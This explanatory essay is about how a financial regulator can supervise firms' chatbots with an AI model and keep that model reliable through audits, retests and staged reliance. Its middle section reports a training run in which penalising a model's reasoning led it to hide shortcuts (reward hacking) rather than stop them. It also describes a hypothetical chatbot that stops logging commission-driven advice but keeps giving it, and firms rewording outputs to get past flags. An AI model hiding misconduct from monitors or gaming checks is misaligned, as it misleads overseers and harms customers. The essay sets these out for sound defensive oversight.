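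Suppose a regulator supervises savings and travel insurance. Each sector produces 500,000 outputs a year, 5,000 of them breaches. Most past enforcement concerned savings, so the model flags 90% of the breaches there but 20% of those in travel insurance. For the table, also suppose that reviewers confirm every real breach they see and that the model wrongly flags 5% of compliant outputs in both sectors.

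| | Real breaches | Share flagged | Breaches found | Breaches expected in 2,000 random cleared cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings, every year | 5,000 | 90% | 4,500 | 2 |
| Insurance, year 1 | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 17 |
| Insurance, year 2 | 5,000 | 10% | 500 | 19 |
| Insurance, year 3 | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 40 |

After the first year, insurance seems to have less than a quarter as many breaches as savings. The regulator trains the next version of the model mostly on savings cases and raises the threshold for flagging insurance cases to reduce its reviewers' workload. The model then finds even fewer insurance breaches, which makes the decision look right. In the third year, insurance breaches double, but the number found stays the same. Insurance now has twice as many breaches as savings, but the regulator's records show a ninth as many.

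A regulator can sensibly concentrate on the sector with more breaches, but it needs a count that doesn't depend on where it has already looked. Reading 2,000 random cleared cases from each sector would take 333 hours and would expose the problem in the first year, because it would find about 17 missed breaches in insurance and two in savings. A small sample is enough to show a gap this wide, although measuring a low miss rate precisely takes many more readings.

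The audit sample should therefore include at least as many cases from the neglected sector as from the familiar one. Engineers can also train the next version on the breaches found in the audit, so that its training data includes some examples the previous version didn't select.

### When firms adapt to whatever passes

Firms that adjust their chatbots to avoid flags may change only the wording, and a count of flags can make this look better than correcting the errors. Suppose a bank's chatbot makes 1,000 errors a year, the supervising model flags 900 of them, and the bank tests two changes. One corrects half the errors, which leaves 450 flags. The other corrects none but rewords the answers so that the model flags only 400. A developer who goes by the number of flags will choose the rewording, and the bank's customers will then receive 600 unflagged errors instead of the 50 that would have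 remained after the correction.

A bank might also use the regulator's past flags to train its chatbot automatically, and the training would favour any change that reduces flags.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty to a model's written reasoning. The penalty was for taking shortcuts, which means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

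The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run in which a penalty reached the model's reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. The penalty probably caused the fall in discussion, because discussion stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, but anyone who had counted only mentions of shortcuts would have wrongly concluded that the problem was shrinking.

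If a regulator penalises only what its monitor can read, AI systems may stop recording misconduct but continue it. For example, a bank's chatbot might note in its log that it is recommending the bank's own fund because the fund earns more commission. If the regulator fines the bank whenever such a note appears, and the bank trains the chatbot to avoid fines, the chatbot could stop writing the notes but keep recommending the fund.

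The analogy is limited because Google penalised evidence of the shortcut rather than the shortcut itself. When a regulator penalises a false statement about a withdrawal fee, the statement itself harms the customer, so a chatbot that stops making it has improved. The danger is greatest for logs, stated reasons and other traces that the customer never sees.

Google gave the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A regulator can't go quite that far, because it can hardly ignore a written admission. It could use logs mainly to decide what to investigate, base penalties on what the customer was told and what they lost, and tell firms not to train their models to keep admissions out of the logs. The regulator may also have less to read in future. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute,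 reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### What flag and overrule rates can reveal

The easiest safeguard to add is an alert for shifts in the model's flag rate or the reviewers' overrule rate, because the regulator already records both. The table shows how each rate would respond to three kinds of change in the million-output example, if reviewers still confirm 85% of real breaches and 10% of false alarms.

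| Change | Flags | Overrule rate | Breaches the model misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58,500 | 78.5% | 1,000 |
| Sensitivity falls to 80% | 57,500 | 79.6% | 2,000 |
| Specificity falls to 94% | 68,400 | 80.1% | 1,000 |
| Breaches double to 20,000 | 67,000 | 69.9% | 2,000 |

An alarm set to a 10% change in flags would go off if specificity fell or if breaches doubled. The overrule rate would help staff tell which had happened, since it drops clearly only when more of the flags are real. But when sensitivity falls, the number of flags changes by less than 2% and the overrule rate by about one percentage point. Real breaches are such a small share of the flags that the model can miss a thousand more of them without much effect on either figure.

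Separate alarms for each firm and product are more useful than one alarm for the whole market. If flags at one bank halve in the week it replaces its chatbot, the bank may have fixed its advice, or the supervising model may be missing the new chatbot's errors. Someone has to read a sample of the bank's cleared cases to find out which.

### A permanent audit sample

Reading a random sample of cleared cases is the only routine check that would reveal a general fall in sensitivity, so the regulator has to keep doing it for as long as it uses the system. Suppose supervisors read 1,000 cleared cases a month, which takes 1,000 hours a year. They would find about 13 missed breaches a year if the model worked as well as it did in testing, and about 25 if its sensitivity fell to 80%.

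Chance alone makes these numbers vary. If the regulator investigates whenever the yearly count reaches 20, it will raise a false alarm in about 4% of years and detect a doubling of misses about 88% of the time. This test is reasonably good, but it takes a year. The regulator can get an answer sooner by reading extra cases after a known change, such as a supplier's update or a bank's move to a new chatbot.

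Managers will also be tempted to cut the audit, because it takes nearly 80 hours to find each missed breach, compared with about half an hour for each breach among the flagged cases. A manager who judges the two by breaches found per hour will move the auditors to the flagged queue, and the regulator will no longer be able to tell whether the model is missing more breaches than before. The official responsible for the routing rule should have a fixed number of audit hours that nobody can reassign when the queue grows.

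### Updates, frozen versions and retests

A regulator can prevent surprise updates by requiring its supplier to provide a *frozen version*, a copy of the model that stays exactly as it was when tested. The regulator will still have to replace it eventually, because suppliers retire old models and a model from 2026 will have no information about a product launched in 2028. Freezing the regulator's model also doesn't stop firms' models from changing. But it lets the regulator decide when to switch, and go back to the old version if the new one is worse.

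Each new version needs a fresh test before it closes any cases. The regulator could repeat the whole launch test, but checking only whether the new version is worse than the old one takes less work. Experts need to read only the cases where the two versions give different verdicts. When the verdicts match, both versions are right or both are wrong, so those cases can't explain any difference in their misses.

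Suppose the regulator runs both versions on 100,000 recent outputs, which contain about 1,000 breaches, and the verdicts differ on 1,000 outputs. Experts would need 83 hours to read those 1,000. If they find 130 breaches that only the old version flagged and 30 that only the new one flagged, the new version misses 100 more breaches than the old one, so its sensitivity is about ten percentage points lower. Reading all 100,000 outputs instead would take more than 8,000 hours. The comparison can't reveal breaches that both versions miss, so the regulator still needs the audit sample.

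The regulator should run the same comparison after changing its prompt or rubric, since rewording an instruction can also shift verdicts. Firms could announce when they replace a chatbot's underlying model, so that auditors know which chatbots need extra checks.

### Secret tests and a public standard

Test cases lose much of their value once suppliers or firms can tune their models to them. The regulator should keep the cases unpublished, retire some of them each year and replace them with cases from the audit. A much higher score on old cases than on new ones can be a sign that the old ones have leaked. If a new version of a model catches 97% of breaches in cases from three years ago but 85% in last month's, it may have been trained on the old cases, although the new ones could also be harder.

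Firms have a right to know the standard they must meet, and they could reasonably suspect that a secret test applies an unpublished rule. The regulator can resolve most of this conflict by publishing its rubric with worked examples, such as the property-bond advertisement and the reasons it fails, and withholding only the cases it uses to test models and the way it draws the audit sample.

That separation fails if the model applies a standard that isn't in the rubric. The rubric might require a "prominent" risk warning, while the model flags every warning printed in smaller type than the main text. Type size is then the real standard, and firms can't discover it by reading the rubric. When the regulator acts on a flag, it should tell the firm which sentence broke which rule and let the firm reply. If reviewers keep finding the same unwritten criterion, the regulator should either add it to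 the rubric or change the prompt so the model stops applying it.

If firms could run the supervising model on their own chatbots, they would catch many errors before any customer saw them, but they could also try thousands of wordings until one passed. A regulator might instead keep its own model private and offer firms a practice model that applies the same rubric. If a bank's chatbot does far better on the practice model than in the human audit, the bank has probably tuned it to the practice model. Keeping the regulator's model private gives only partial protection, because language models share many blind spots, and wording that gets past one will often get past the other.

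Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the tests are any good. Independent examiners who see the cases in confidence can do some of this checking.

### Returning to manual review

The regulator needs a plan for when the system fails. Reading all one million outputs would take about 52 people, and the regulator may employ only three by then. The plan therefore has to specify what those three will read first, for example sensitive categories, complaints and a random sample of everything else.

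Smaller steps will often be enough. Staff could restore the last version that passed its test, or stop automatic clearance only for the affected product. If the fault concerns pensions, and these make up 2% of outputs, people would have to read 20,000 outputs a year. That would take about 1,667 hours, or roughly one person's full-time work.

Cases that closed before anyone discovered the fault also need rechecking. If the fault lasted three months, the system will have cleared about 235,000 cases in that time. The regulator can run them through the previous version and have people read any flagged cases, but only if it has stored each output, the accompanying documents and a record of which version produced the verdict.

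The regulator should decide in advance what audit result would require action, such as 20 missed breaches in a year, and name the person who can take it. After a year or two, managers will have moved staff to other work and will have a strong reason to explain away a bad result. Switching the model off for an occasional day would show whether the remaining reviewers can still manage without it.

### Staged reliance in Utah

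A regulator can limit the damage from early mistakes by handing over decisions gradually. Utah is trying this with Nolla Health, a company whose AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. People check the AI directly in this pilot, so it is an example of how to increase reliance on AI in stages, but not evidence that AI can supervise AI.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the next stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, a physician checks a sample every week. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, instead reports that two physicians independently approve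 each of the first prescriptions and that the final sample is 10% a month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move up a stage, the system must reach 95% agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing.

The 3/*n* rule shows how much a perfect record at each stage would prove. The table also includes a system that barely reaches 95% agreement.

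| Result | With 95% confidence, the true rate is below |
|---|---|
| No errors in 100 cases | 3% |
| No errors in 500 cases | 0.6% |
| 5 disagreements in 100 cases | About 10% |
| 25 disagreements in 500 cases | About 7% |

Even 500 error-free cases are compatible with up to 60 wrong prescriptions in the next 10,000. Rare harms are even harder to rule out. If a treatment caused a serious reaction in one patient in 1,000, there would be a 61% chance that none of 500 patients had one.

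These limits may be acceptable for acne. The system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, it doesn't handle severe cases, and patients can message a physician at any time. The narrow task also leaves less room for drift, since the list of treatments changes only when someone edits it.

The final sample would catch a common fault fairly quickly, provided the physician recognised the mistake. Suppose the system issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and an update made ten of them wrong each month. A 10% sample would have about a 65% chance of including at least one of the errors in the first month, and about a 96% chance within three months.

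Utah's contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), has several terms that a financial regulator could borrow. It expires after 12 months, so continued use needs a new decision. All parties must approve changes to the safety protocol in writing. The company may not exclude its liability for harm in its terms of service, and it may not imply that the state endorses its technology. A financial regulator could similarly ban a bank whose chatbot has received no flags from advertising that as official approval.

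The patient numbers would be a poor guide for a supervising model. If 1% of outputs are breaches, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none, in which case a model that passed everything would have a perfect record. A regulator should therefore count breaches rather than cases when deciding whether to end a stage. For example, it could end a stage only once the model has caught 59 breaches in a row, the number needed to support a 5% limit on misses.

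In the first stage, people would read every output and the model would not close any cases. In the second, the model would close cases and people would read all of them afterwards. In the third, people would read only the audit sample. The regulator should also be ready to move back a stage. If the supplier replaces the model, the old version's record is weak evidence of the new one's reliability, so people should again read every case the new model closes until it has its own record.
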